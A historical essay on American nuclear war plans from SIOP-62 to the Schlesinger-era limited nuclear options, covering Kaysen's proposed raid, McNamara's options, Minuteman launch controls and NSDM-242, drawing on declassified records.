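This drawback is real, but its importance depends on the 90 per cent requirement. With the original four weapons, damage expectancy in the second case is still 79 per cent, so a president willing to accept 75 per cent could spare the air defences without adding any weapons. In his draft directive of August 1960, Gates asked for a 90 per cent probability of severe damage to nuclear forces and major control centres. The government chose that figure, although physics and Soviet defences determined how many weapons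 it took to reach it.

The corridors also don't explain why the president had to attack everything else. Bombers could fly past a city without destroying it, and it is hard to see how attacking Chinese cities would have helped them reach Moscow.

Lemnitzer gave Kennedy a different argument about cities. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were military, but many of these were close to cities, and fallout would spread from all of them. Soviet leaders might therefore be unable to tell that the Americans were trying to spare cities, he argued, and many millions of people would die anyway. He was probably right about an attack on 800 aim points, but the argument is much weaker against a small attack, such as the one Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, was proposing that same month.

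Two of the military objections were stronger. The staff had no quick way to rework the plan after the order to execute it. Keeping a reserve was sensible, but most of the weapons the president held back might not have lasted long enough to be used later. In 1961, bombers stood on known airfields, and the country had few missiles that could survive an attack. Even in August 1962, the Navy had only five Polaris submarines on patrol.

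The Joint Chiefs also argued that the plan had to be simple. Lemnitzer (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15*, wrote that an all-out Soviet attack would disrupt communications and control so badly that having many options would "contribute to confusion". He told Kennedy almost the same thing three months later. The worry about communications was reasonable, and Eisenhower had already authorized some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president. But the argument applies to retaliation after a surprise attack. If the United States struck first, its communications would be intact when the president gave the order, and he might have had many hours to decide, yet the Joint Chiefs offered him the same combined attack on forces and cities.

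### Who benefited, and who could check

SIOP-62 exceeded the directive's minimum assurance of 75 per cent, meaning the probability that a weapon would reach the point where it could attack its target. The plan averaged 85 per cent, and 95 per cent for targets that directly threatened the United States. Burke pointed out that at such levels planners were on "the flat part of the curve", where each added weapon brings little. In the illustrative calculation, similarly, the first weapon gives a 48 per cent chance of destroying the target, the fourth adds about seven points and a fifth would add less than four.

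The Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commands complained that the plan would do too much damage and kill too many people. They wanted the planners to count fire and radiation as well as blast, which would reduce the number of weapons each target needed. Under the existing rules, a city like Nagasaki would receive three 80-kiloton weapons, whereas the bomb that devastated Nagasaki in 1945 yielded about 22 kilotons.

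The planners were less cautious about fallout on friendly countries. To estimate it, they assumed one weapon would explode at each aim point, even where they had assigned several. According to SAC's 1964 history, the plan stayed within the Joint Chiefs' radiation limits because many weapons would explode in the air instead of on the ground. But Burr reports that the staff's earlier history says radiation would have exceeded those limits.

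Some officers thought the Air Force stood to gain from high requirements. Admiral Roy Johnson, who became deputy director of the planning staff in 1962, recalled that SAC's people wanted to "kill, overkill, overkill" because it brought them prestige, more forces and a larger budget. Burke had expected this from the start. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1960), he told Gates in August 1960 that the target list could change force levels and "the whole budget procedure" if nobody examined it closely.

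Burke was not neutral, since the Navy competed with the Air Force for money and did not want SAC choosing targets for its submarines. Gates also had institutional motives. He told Burke that the arrangement would let the Joint Chiefs "get hold of SAC" and protect the Navy from a later reorganisation that might put its nuclear forces under Air Force command. Kistiakowsky's criticism carries more weight because he had no service's interests to defend.

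The staff's organisation made restraint unlikely, even without bad motives. Air Force officers held every key post except deputy director, and nearly all of them also had a job in SAC. They allocated whatever weapons the services supplied, and as Burr notes, nobody in the military or the civilian government was responsible for deciding how many weapons were appropriate.

Secrecy made outside criticism harder. The officers who created the plan introduced a new classification, Extremely Sensitive Information, to restrict it to people who needed to know. In August 1961 Power used secrecy to limit testing by other Americans, after the Navy sent him the results of its own war game of SIOP-62. He thought the game's assumptions were unrealistic and complained that civilian organisations had seen sensitive information about American forces and tactics. The Navy denied that anything had leaked. Power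 nevertheless stopped the games that his own officers were playing by hand, had the material from them destroyed and asked the Joint Chiefs to tell other commands to stop war-gaming SAC's forces.

In November the Joint Chiefs compromised by barring civilian contractors from games of current war plans but letting commanders evaluate the parts that directly concerned them. By then Lemnitzer had already warned Kennedy that leaving out any category of targets would reduce the plan's effectiveness "in varying degree". The published text of his briefing has no estimate of how much effectiveness the plan would lose if Kennedy spared the cities or China.

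## Kennedy and McNamara's attempt to add choices, 1961–1968

In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers until December to accept a new status for West Berlin, their enclave inside East Germany. American contingency plans called for increasingly large ground operations to reopen the routes to the city if the Soviets blocked them. If Soviet troops defeated them all, the United States would have had to give way or start a general war, and its only plan for general war was SIOP-62. On 7 July McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned Kennedy that the plan was "dangerously rigid" and might leave him very little choice, according to The American Prospect.

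Carl Kaysen (1961), a Harvard economist working for Bundy, asked in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* whether a president would really kill more than half of the Soviet population because three American divisions had failed to break through to Berlin. He addressed the memorandum, dated 5 September, to General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative. Kaysen expected the Soviets to detect such a large attack in time to fire at American and European cities, and he proposed a much smaller one.

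### Forty-one bombers

Kaysen ruled out missiles, which were few, unreliable and hard to coordinate. He then counted 88 aim points from which the Soviet Union could strike the United States: 46 for the home bases of its bombers, 26 for the forward bases they would fly through, and 16 for missile sites. The attack on the forward bases could wait an hour, which left 62 aim points to hit first. Twenty-one of those were close enough to another for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers could hit all 62. He assumed that a quarter of the aircraft would drop out on the way, so 55 would have to take off.

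The bombers would cross the Soviet border at low altitude in many different places and drop their first bombs within fifteen minutes of one another. They would not need to blast corridors through the air defences, and that need had been the most concrete military reason for keeping SIOP-62 whole. Kaysen thought the first raid might kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, and probably not much more than 500,000. Most American forces would stay in reserve. Kennedy would offer Khrushchev terms and tell him that these forces would spare Soviet cities as long as he spared American ones.

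Kaysen acknowledged that the raid was risky. He estimated that between 5 and 13 million Americans would die if surviving Soviet forces landed only a few megatons on American cities, because a few large weapons could wipe out New York and Chicago. American intelligence had located only about half of the missile sites he allowed for. He left the medium-range missiles facing Europe to a later wave of attacks or to deterrence.

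The timing was also doubtful. Kennedy asked his advisers how quickly the Soviets could launch their missiles. Lemnitzer replied on 27 September that it would take up to three hours from routine standby, but only five to ten minutes if the crews were on alert and the missiles fuelled (Burr 2001, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*). Kaysen wanted planners to assume that both sides were already on high alert. A Soviet crew on high alert might have launched after the first bomb fell and before the last bomber arrived.

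His best argument was that the choice might be between this attack and SIOP-62, rather than between attacking and holding back. That holds only if a president has already decided to use nuclear weapons. A president who has not decided may find it easier to order a raid that kills half a million people than one that kills a hundred million, so a smaller option can make nuclear war both less destructive and more likely.

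### The questions for General Power

Kaysen also worried about false alarms. Bombers needed roughly six hours to reach the line where they would wait for orders. If the president recalled them there, they would need about eight hours on the ground after returning before they could take off again. By then another 22 per cent of the full force would have launched too. The aircraft still at their bases had lower-priority targets, chosen on the assumption that the first wave had already struck. Kaysen feared that commanders would therefore resist calling any alarm false, since admitting the mistake would leave the country weaker during a crisis.

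General Maxwell Taylor, in his *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*, passed on a list of questions for General Power to answer when he met Kennedy the next day. Power was to explain whether the president could exclude some targets or whole areas, and at what risk. He was also to explain whether anyone could hold back the other weapons assigned to a target once one had destroyed it, and what would happen after a false alarm. Another question, written in the president's voice, was whether he was correct to assume that he could stop the attack at any time if the enemy surrendered.

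Officers said that flexibility would reduce military effectiveness. In a covering note, Taylor also asked whether the loss was serious enough to rule the option out, a question Lemnitzer's briefing had left open the week before. He asked the officers to distinguish the controls they already had from those they expected to have later.

Major William Smith, a member of Taylor's staff, had already told Taylor that commanders could not hold back selected parts of the alert force once it had launched. Smith wrote this in a summary of Kaysen's memorandum, published as the National Security Archive's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961).

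Only a brief record of the meeting on 20 September survives, and little of it concerns the questions. According to Burr, Power disputed the intelligence estimate that the Soviets had only about twenty launch pads for intercontinental missiles. He asked for new spy flights and advised striking first if general war became inevitable. On 11 October, Lemnitzer replied to Kaysen's paper. He called SIOP-62 "far better than anything previously in existence" and agreed that more flexibility was desirable, but argued that it had to wait for forces that could survive an attack. He did not object to striking first, which American plans already allowed for. Burr reads the reply as a tacit rejection that left Kennedy with no military alternative to the massive attack. Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October, so Kennedy did not have to test what he could order.

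### How McNamara's guidance became SIOP-63

Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara began pressing for options well before Kaysen wrote. In May 1961 he asked the Joint Chiefs how they could hold forces in reserve, avoid striking cities and government centres, and leave individual countries out of an attack. Lemnitzer, replying for them in June, accepted the aim of greater control but warned that announcing a policy of controlled response and pauses for negotiation would weaken deterrence. The Joint Chiefs also refused to adopt any procedure that relied on a "conjectured intent or response by the enemy" and reduced their ability to fight an all-out war.

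Kaysen and the military planners disagreed mainly about whether Soviet targeting might depend on American targeting, a possibility he complained they never considered. They expected the Soviets to attack cities whatever the United States did, so they saw nothing to gain by sparing Soviet cities. Kaysen thought the Soviets might return American restraint. Neither he nor the planners had much evidence about what Soviet leaders would do, but a plan built on the planners' assumption would still work if the Soviets showed no restraint.

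Power saw no need for new guidance. He told the Joint Chiefs in February, June and July that he could prepare the next plan under the old instructions or with the old methods. The Atlantic and Pacific commanders' representatives on his own staff disagreed. They wanted a smaller target list and a reserve, and they predicted that unchanged methods would reproduce the faults of SIOP-62. The new guidance reached Nebraska on 30 October 1961, three months late. Strategic Air Command's history of SIOP-63 describes how it divided the war into three tasks:

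- Task I was to destroy Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces while sparing people, industry and the national military command.
- Task II covered other military targets outside major cities.
- Task III covered military forces, industry and government centres in the cities.

The president could combine the tasks in five ways.

| Option | Circumstances | Tasks carried out | Forces held back |
|---|---|---|---|
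| I | The United States strikes first, on firm evidence of a coming attack | I | Those for Tasks II and III |
| II | As in Option I | I and II | Those for Task III |
| III | Warning that an attack is under way | I | Those for Tasks II and III |
| IV | As in Option III | I and II | Those for Task III |
| V | As in Option III | I, II and III | None |

Under any option, the president could also spare China or any of the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies. SIOP-63 gave him attacks with different purposes, whereas SIOP-62 had let a president wait and send more weapons. Preparing SIOP-63 took eight months, twice as long as the first plan, because the same bomber might have a different target under each option.

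But the guidance also told planners to favour Option V, the all-out attack, wherever the options competed for forces. Option III, the most restrained form of retaliation, came last. The guidance called its use a remote possibility, and Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would ever order it. Planners therefore prepared least for a case in which a president wanted to answer a limited Soviet attack by striking only Soviet nuclear forces.

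SIOP-63 needed its few missiles for the first strike on Soviet nuclear weapons, so its reserve had to consist of bombers, which were easier to destroy on the ground. The planners lowered explosive yields and raised the height of explosions, but predicted fallout still exceeded the Joint Chiefs' limits in some places. The plan took effect on 1 August 1962 with 3,419 weapons, about 150 more than the Joint Chiefs had counted in SIOP-62's full force.

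Strategic Air Command's historian counted as many as 4,000 possible courses of action in the plan. The figure presumably comes from multiplying options, countries and stages of readiness, and most of the results would have been variations on a very large attack. The historian also acknowledged a more serious weakness, which was that selective attacks depended on central control, and a Soviet attack would probably have cut the communications this required. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, the planning staff's deputy director until January 1962, did not trust those communications to survive and preferred to rely on field commanders to do their best.

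McNamara accepted the plan before he had figures for judging it. The day before his briefing, two of his civilian aides, Alain Enthoven and Fred Payne, advised him that the planners had followed the guidance and that he need not reject their work. He asked only afterwards for the number of weapons, the expected deaths and the surviving Soviet forces under each option, with war games to produce the estimates by 1 October. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the plan gives these details and also shows how little direct access the president had to the options. Lemnitzer had told Kennedy that the president could not carry out the plan without consulting the Pentagon, and an aide recorded on 1 August that the emergency briefcase therefore lacked certain information, which the government still withholds. After Kennedy's briefing in September, Lemnitzer suggested keeping the briefing book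 in the Joint Chiefs' war room, a few minutes from the White House.

Five weeks later, during the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the Western Hemisphere with "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union". The threat did not reflect the distinctions his administration had just put into the plan, but it was meant to deter, and he might have ordered something else if a missile had been fired.

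### Fifty missiles at a time

The planned options also required weapons that could carry them out. The Minuteman, a new solid-fuel, land-based missile, could launch within two minutes. John Rubel, a senior Pentagon research official, and Desmond Ball, an Australian historian of American strategy, both write that the original design fired a squadron of fifty missiles together, with no way to select some or stop the rest. Rubel wrote to the Air Force about the missile in November 1960, while Eisenhower was still president. McNamara took up the issue in April 1961, and that summer the Air Force appointed a committee under James Fletcher, an aerospace executive.

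Air Force Systems Command's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) largely confirms the description. A squadron had five underground control centres, each responsible for ten unmanned silos, and a launch order passed by cable to all fifty. The crews could fire the missiles at once or in a "ripple" lasting up to half an hour. The president could have withheld the 600 planned missiles only in blocks of fifty. Each missile was set for one target, and to change it, technicians had to turn the missile in its silo by hand and realign its guidance on a star.

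Crews could send a stop order, but it would not have been much use to a president. If one crew sent a launch order by mistake or out of malice, another could suspend it with an "inhibit" order. A second launch order would then restart the countdown despite the inhibit order, because the designers did not want one saboteur to be able to block the squadron. After an inhibited launch, all fifty missiles stayed primed until someone reset each silo. The committee pointed out that the crews would be "quite trigger happy" at that point, and that one more order from a different control centre would fire all the missiles.

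The reasons for the salvo were that missiles that left quickly could not be destroyed in their silos, and missiles that arrived within about thirty seconds of one another could overwhelm a missile defence. Fletcher's committee accepted both points but treated the salvo as a special case of selective launch. Its most compelling argument for selective launch was that any nuclear conflict might grow into an all-out exchange, and that a plan should make this harder. The committee noted that both sides had tacitly kept the Korean War limited.

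The committee compared several designs. One, from Boeing and an engineer at the RAND Corporation, let crews launch any missile at any of six stored targets, but the Air Force could not install it before the fifth wing of missiles. The committee preferred a system that could be installed from the first wing. In this system, a separate switch in each control centre had to enable the missiles before the silo doors would open or the engines ignite. The switch was mainly meant to prevent accidents, but crews could also use it to hold back some missiles or interrupt a ripple.

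This design would have left a president with much less choice after an enemy attack than before it. Fifty missiles with six targets each give 300 possible targets. If only one control centre survived, its crew could choose among six targets for each of its own ten missiles but could send the other forty only to the targets already set, which leaves 10 × 6 + 40 = 100 possible targets. The crew also could not fire those forty one by one.

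The Air Force changed the Minuteman so that crews could launch the missiles selectively, and the Minuteman II, which entered service in the mid-1960s, stored eight targets. Fletcher's committee had foreseen that such improvements would move the difficulty to higher levels of command. The main command network was built to send simple, prepared war plans, and the committee could not see how a leader would choose well among "the multitude of possibilities" that flexible missiles allowed.

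### Locks and zeros

National Security Action Memorandum 160, which Kennedy signed in June 1962, addressed the danger that someone might use a nuclear weapon without his order. It required permissive action links on nuclear weapons assigned to NATO in Europe, whether American or allied forces held them. These coded locks keep a weapon from being armed until someone enters the right number. They strengthen the president's power to withhold the weapons, because troops without the code cannot fire them, but they do not help him change or stop an attack.

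The memorandum did not cover Minuteman, which later received its own coded control on the step that enables the missiles. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a leading scholar of nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that SAC had set this code to eight zeros and left it there until 1977. By his account, crews following the launch checklist had to make sure that nobody had dialled in any digit other than zero. He reported that McNamara, who believed he had put working locks on the missiles, was outraged to hear it. The Air Force has denied the story and says that no one ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

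Blair's testimony deserves weight because he had worked with the equipment, and the motive he attributes to SAC is plausible, since its officers feared that a missing code would block a launch in wartime. But the denial is unqualified, and outsiders cannot settle the dispute without a checklist from the period. If Blair was right, the president's lock existed for years without restraining anybody. Two-man crews and the need for a second control centre to agree would still have hindered an unauthorized launch, but those safeguards depended on the crews themselves rather than on a code that only higher authority held.

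### Why McNamara stopped talking about sparing cities

McNamara explained the thinking behind SIOP-63 to NATO ministers in May 1962 and to the public in a June speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan. The United States would aim at the enemy's military forces and keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy the enemy's cities, giving it a reason to spare American ones. This became known as the "no cities" doctrine. Within about two years, he had largely replaced it in public with "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the Soviet Union as a society. In 1965 he defined that as killing a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and destroying about two-thirds of Soviet industry. By 1968 he had lowered the figures to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of the industry.

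One reason for the change was that "no cities" needed Soviet cooperation. The Joint Chiefs had warned in 1961 that such a policy could work only if the enemy acquired forces that allowed him to follow it too. A country with a few vulnerable missiles has little reason to hold them back while its opponent destroys them. Soviet leaders could also easily see an American promise to attack only military forces as preparation for a first strike. Another reason was that a disarming attack became less likely to succeed as the Soviets put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines.

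The doctrine was also expensive because it aimed to destroy the enemy's weapons, so every new Soviet missile justified more American ones. The military already wanted large numbers. In his *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961), General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, objected that McNamara's cuts to the strategic forces the services had recommended were "not justified". According to The American Prospect, LeMay asked for at least 2,400 Minuteman missiles and Power asked for 10,000. McNamara and Kennedy settled on 1,000. Assured destruction helped justify that limit, because the Soviet Union had only so many large cities and, past a certain point, more weapons would add little destruction.

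Assured destruction was mainly a rule for deciding how many weapons to buy. The officers drafting the war plan in Nebraska followed the planning guidance, which still put Soviet nuclear forces first. In November 1962 the Joint Chiefs called their changes for SIOP-64 "minor" and thought a significant departure neither necessary nor desirable, according to the State Department. McNamara went on to speak of destroying Soviet society while most of the plan's targets remained military. The contradiction helped him in budget arguments, but it probably did not help future presidents. Once the public measure of success was the ability to destroy cities, nobody had to show that a small attack would work.

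### What a president could order by 1968

By the time McNamara left office in February 1968, the president had choices that Kennedy had lacked in the summer of 1961. He could attack Soviet nuclear forces while holding back the weapons meant for cities. He could leave China out of an attack under a standing provision instead of having to improvise. Missile crews could fire only some of a squadron's missiles.

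The president still had nothing resembling Kaysen's raid. The smallest task in the plan was to attack all the nuclear forces of the Soviet Union and China, so it grew as those forces grew. In 1961 Kaysen had allowed for eight Soviet missile sites, but by 1968 the Soviets had hundreds of silos. In 1969 Nixon's advisers found that even the smallest option was enormous. A president who wanted to answer a single explosion, or to fire a few weapons as a warning, would have had to ask for a new plan.

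The larger gain was the ability to delay retaliation. By 1967 the Navy had 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles, and the Air Force had 1,000 Minutemen in hardened silos. Lyndon Johnson's advisers could promise him that enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to retaliate later, which Kennedy's advisers could not have done in 1961. The submarines largely met the Joint Chiefs' old condition for restraint, yet the five options of 1962 had hardly changed.

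## Limited nuclear options from Nixon to the end of the Cold War, 1969–1991

On 27 January 1969, a week after Richard Nixon's inauguration, a colonel from the Joint Staff briefed him at the Pentagon on SIOP-4, which kept the basic structure of SIOP-63. The briefing startled Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger. According to *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* (Burr, 2005), they could not see how any of the attacks could be used, or even credibly threatened, in a crisis in Europe, the Middle East or Asia. In May, Nixon took part in an exercise aboard the airborne command post on a flight home from Florida. His chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that it was "pretty scary" and that Nixon had asked many questions, especially about the "kill results".

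### Five options and at least 2,500 warheads

SIOP-4 kept the three tasks of SIOP-63 under new names: Alpha for nuclear forces, Bravo for other military targets outside cities, and Charlie for targets in cities, including 70 per cent of urban industry. Alpha now also covered the main political and military command centres. Burr gives approximate figures for the five options in 1971.

| Circumstances | Tasks | Weapons | Installations attacked |
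|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | Alpha | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Pre-emptive | Alpha, Bravo | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Pre-emptive | Alpha, Bravo, Charlie | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | Alpha, Bravo, Charlie | 4,000 | 6,400 |
| Retaliatory | Alpha, Bravo | 3,200 | 2,100 |

The options were more alike than they appear in the list. Leaving Charlie out of a pre-emptive attack spared 4,300 installations but removed only 700 of the 4,200 weapons, presumably because one weapon could cover many installations in the same city. Unlike SIOP-63, the list also had no option for retaliating against nuclear forces alone. A president answering a small Soviet attack would have had to start from an attack using about 3,200 weapons. He could then withhold attacks on the command centres in Moscow and Beijing, or on whole countries, but sparing China would have removed only about 600 weapons from even the largest attack.

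In June 1973 an interagency working group also counted five options, the smallest of which used 2,500 warheads in recent versions of the plan, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*. Overseas commanders had contingency plans for using fewer weapons, but no national guidance on what such attacks should achieve.

### Kissinger's requests

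Kissinger began asking for "smaller packages" within weeks of the first briefing. At a meeting in May 1969 he argued that a Soviet leader might prefer a limited attack, because deciding to kill 180 million people would not be rational. R. Jack Smith of the CIA called a limited attack the "least likely contingency" and said he could not believe that the Soviets would fire just a few missiles at the United States.

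That July Kissinger asked the Pentagon to study how American forces would cope with "less than all-out" attacks. The study found that the forces had a "good capability" to carry out a prepared attack, but that the command centres could not both survive and manage a limited nuclear war. Neither the main centre in the Pentagon nor its alternate in Maryland was likely to survive. In a separate report that year, the Joint Chiefs argued that the SIOP was fine as it was and that changing it would weaken it. Kissinger wrote "What does this mean?" on the covering memorandum.

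Kissinger flew to SAC headquarters in March 1970 to see for himself. General Bruce Holloway, SAC's commander, reported that Kissinger had shown interest in the plan's flexibility, but that SAC officers had deliberately not gone into "certain aspects of the SIOP". In a telephone call on the day of Holloway's report, Kissinger seemed unimpressed by "limited options" that used an "enormous number of missiles".

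In July Kissinger urged Nixon to order a review of what he called the "horror strategy", but Nixon showed little enthusiasm. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, commissioned one a few weeks later. The Joint Chiefs finished it in April 1971, and a White House committee drew on it to conclude that American forces could not destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Those forces could therefore do little to limit damage to the United States, the main purpose of the Alpha attacks. This finding probably strengthened the case for limited options more than Kissinger's complaints had, because if no attack could disarm the Soviet Union, the remaining way to limit the damage was to persuade Soviet leaders to stop.

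### From the Foster panel to NSDM-242

Early in 1972 Laird asked John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, to lead a panel on whether the war plans were flexible enough for a crisis. The Foster panel proposed adding selective and limited options to the existing major attacks, to try to end a war "quickly and at a low level of destruction". If that failed, American forces would try to minimize the enemy's remaining military power and capacity to recover, not merely destroy its population and industry.

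Kissinger agreed with these principles but told the panel he could not grasp them until someone showed him what they meant in practice. According to a note of the conversation published by the National Security Archive, he thought a new president should spend about two days going through the options and their consequences, until he understood them "in his bones". He also described Nixon's method in earlier crises as pushing "so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think Nixon might be crazy. Kissinger evidently wanted limited options for making threats as well as for limiting a war.

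SAC officers were studying smaller attacks of their own, but General John Meyer, Holloway's successor, said they needed a presidential directive before they could design real ones. He doubted that the Soviets would see any attack of more than a few missiles "as limited," particularly in a crisis.

In 1973 Foster led the interagency working group, which brought in the State Department, the CIA and the White House staff. The group concluded that existing forces could carry out the new policy to a useful degree, and that writing the plans would take about 24 months. But at a Pentagon breakfast on 9 August, William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, called the draft directive "deceptive", according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973). He said the forces were not flexible enough and the president should not think he would have these options just because he had approved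 them.

James Schlesinger, the new secretary of defense, replied that nobody could build the flexibility into the forces without knowing what was wanted. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, hoped to involve Nixon in exercises. Kissinger wanted to know first which options Nixon would have, because the president would not authorize nuclear weapons "in the blind". Kissinger and Moorer both compared the problem to the chicken and the egg. Later that day Kissinger told the military to start planning as though the president had already signed.

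Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242) on 17 January 1974. It called for a wide range of limited options that would set clear boundaries on an attack, show restraint and give the enemy a chance to reconsider. Kissinger had recommended it in a memorandum titled *Nuclear Policy*, telling Nixon that no president had ever issued guidance on how to plan for a nuclear conflict. Kissinger promised the first limited options within three months.

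Schlesinger had already described parts of the policy to reporters, emphasizing attacks on military forces, and it became known as the Schlesinger doctrine. In March he argued publicly that the country needed "options other than suicide or surrender", in a statement that Air & Space Forces Magazine reprinted in *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options*.

### Major, selected, limited and regional options

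Schlesinger turned the directive into instructions for planners in April 1974. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974) sets out four kinds of attack. Planners put the major and selected options in the SIOP. Regional and other commanders prepared the two smaller kinds outside it, and the Joint Chiefs approved them.

| Kind of option | What it was | Example or typical use |
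|---|---|---|
| Major | A massive attack on the Soviet Union or China and its allies | All Soviet military targets, with or without the industry needed for recovery |
| Selected | Part of the military portion of a major attack, which the president could order separately | Air bases from which Soviet aircraft threatened Western Europe |
| Limited | A generally small attack on fixed targets, prepared in advance or during a crisis | A reply to a few Soviet weapons |
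| Regional | An attack by forces already in a region on the enemy troops fighting there | Nuclear strikes on an advancing army and its supplies |

The guidance listed four major options and eleven selected ones, with targets and permitted withholds for each. It described limited options only in general terms, though they were the main new feature. Burr suggests this may be because plausible limited options were hard to devise.

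The guidance also set some exact boundaries. Under the "urban" withhold, planners left out targets in or beside cities of at least 100,000 people. A target counted as beside a city if attacking it would cause moderate damage to at least 10 per cent of the city's residential floor space. Planners could make exceptions where the rule would seriously weaken an attack. Their damage calculations still left out fire, so an attack that met the rule might have burned far more of a city than they expected.

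Another withhold protected the sensors and communications that Soviet leaders would need to see that an attack was limited. But the selected option against Soviet nuclear forces that threatened the United States included the sensors as targets unless the president withheld them. Without the sensors, Soviet leaders might not have been able to tell that the United States was sparing their cities.

SIOP-5, the first war plan written under this guidance, took effect on 1 January 1976, according to the Alexander Hamilton Society's *The Lost Logic of Limited Nuclear Options*.

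### A strike on Soviet oil

On 2 December 1974, Schlesinger and the service chiefs discussed one example, a limited attack on Soviet oil and fuel facilities, for which SAC had prepared a briefing. The Department of Defense's *Limited Nuclear Option (LNO) Discussion* (1974) contains rough notes of the meeting, from which the government has removed several passages.

The attack would already have caused few deaths away from its targets. Planners could reduce them further by using lower-yield warheads and single-warhead Minuteman missiles. Schlesinger wanted to avoid unnecessary deaths because they would give the Soviets more reason to escalate. For the same reason, the head of the Navy opposed adding what seems to have been an attack on the radio links to Soviet submarines, saying it would defeat the purpose of a limited attack.

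When asked how the Soviets would react, Schlesinger predicted that their current leaders would probably back down, "as always before", but that the next generation might be tougher. The option's value depended on this prediction, because destroying oil facilities would probably not stop an army that already had fuel. SAC's commander said only that it depended on the situation, and that the strike was better than many existing options.

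Kissinger, who is not listed as present, had the opposite concern. In another 1974 Pentagon memorandum, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Too Mild a Nuclear Option*, he complained that many of the proposed options were "too timid". He thought a mild attack would lead the enemy to carry on, reply in kind or both, and that only a decisive military effect would persuade the enemy to stop. At the 1973 breakfast, by contrast, Schlesinger had leaned toward escalating slowly once nuclear weapons were involved.

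It is hard to see how planners could have satisfied both men. The Soviets might not have regarded an attack big enough to change the course of a war as limited. If Meyer was right, they would not have regarded any attack of more than a few missiles as limited. The interagency group had also judged that the risk of escalation was higher if an attack was large, hit strategic forces or fell on a superpower's own territory. The oil strike's targets were not strategic forces, but they were inside the Soviet Union. Moorer had said at the breakfast that attacking Soviet territory "certainly risks a general war". Schlesinger was not sure that a very limited strike there was more hazardous than destroying every airfield in Poland.

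The head of the Air Force argued that flying reconnaissance aircraft through Soviet defences, without attacking anything, would by itself persuasively demonstrate that American forces could get through. He said precise non-nuclear attacks on hardened hangars would also demonstrate American capability. These alternatives weakened the case for using nuclear weapons at all.

Eleven months after NSDM-242, officials still had to work out the political guidance for limited options. Schlesinger saw no need to rush and thought the country would need the options by about 1979. But he asked how much "SIOP worship" there was among the officers who would have to develop them. General George Brown, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the Vietnam War had broken that attitude, because bombers and carriers had left their SIOP duties to fight there. He worried instead that crews who lost their "religion"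 about the main mission would let their skills decline.

### Restoring choice or making nuclear use easier

The argument for limited options began with the growth of Soviet forces. Once the Soviet Union could destroy the United States even after an American first strike, answering an invasion of Iran or West Germany with 2,500 warheads would have been suicidal. An opponent might not believe a threat to do so, but had more reason to believe a threat of a small strike, because a president might order one. Kissinger feared that without plans for limited strikes the government would be "paralyzed in a crisis". He also called it "the height of immorality" to have no option except killing 80 million people.

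Supporters could defend limited options without claiming that escalation would be easy to control. General Richard Yudkin, an Air Force planner, acknowledged in 1969 that using a few nuclear weapons would increase the pressure on both sides for an all-out attack, but he argued that the pressures against one would still be stronger. The interagency group presented the new policy as giving the president a chance to try to control escalation, without committing him to try. A 1977 Pentagon report added that, given the stakes, even a low chance of success justified the attempt unless someone had a clearly better approach.

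As with Kaysen's raid, this reasoning is much stronger for a president already facing a nuclear war than for one who could still avoid it. The working group wanted options for both situations.

In December 1973, Winston Lord, who ran the State Department's planning staff, sent Kissinger a paper that accepted the value of flexibility but warned against relying on it. Lord's staff feared that the policy might damage deterrence and make officials overconfident that nuclear escalation would work in many situations. Kissinger wrote on the paper, "Good paper though I disagree with much of it."

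A war game reported to Schlesinger a few weeks later suggests that the fear was reasonable. In the scenario, two Soviet divisions crossed into Iran and the United States lacked the conventional forces to save Tehran. The American side authorized 85 nuclear weapons and launched 54 of them in Iran, according to the National Security Archive's *1974 U.S. War Game Launched 54 Nuclear Weapons in Iran* (2015). The memorandum to Schlesinger expressed optimism that such "limited use" could send a signal and avoid a wider war. But a game among Americans is weak evidence of how Soviet leaders would respond to 54 nuclear explosions among or near their troops.

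The best available evidence on that question did not reassure the planners. Kissinger believed that the Soviets "will be looking for excuses not to escalate", while William Colby, the director of the CIA, thought they might escalate through a misunderstanding. In an August 1974 study, the CIA judged that the Soviets would probably develop ways to fight limited nuclear wars in Europe or against China. It considered them less likely to adopt the idea for attacks between continents, such as an American strike on Soviet oil.

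The signal could also be ambiguous. Schlesinger's own example at the breakfast was an attack on Soviet forces along the Chinese border. He said it might lead Moscow to think that the United States and China were allies, whether or not they were.

Allied governments worried that the United States might try to keep its own territory out of a nuclear war if it could fight one in Europe with weapons based there. The working group knew of this concern and disagreed over whether to have a separate category of regional options. Its members also expected advocates of new weapons to use the policy to lobby for their programmes. Schlesinger had argued in 1972 that limited strikes would need missiles accurate enough to destroy hardened targets. In 1977, however, the Pentagon reported that the new plans had not yet required it to buy any new systems.

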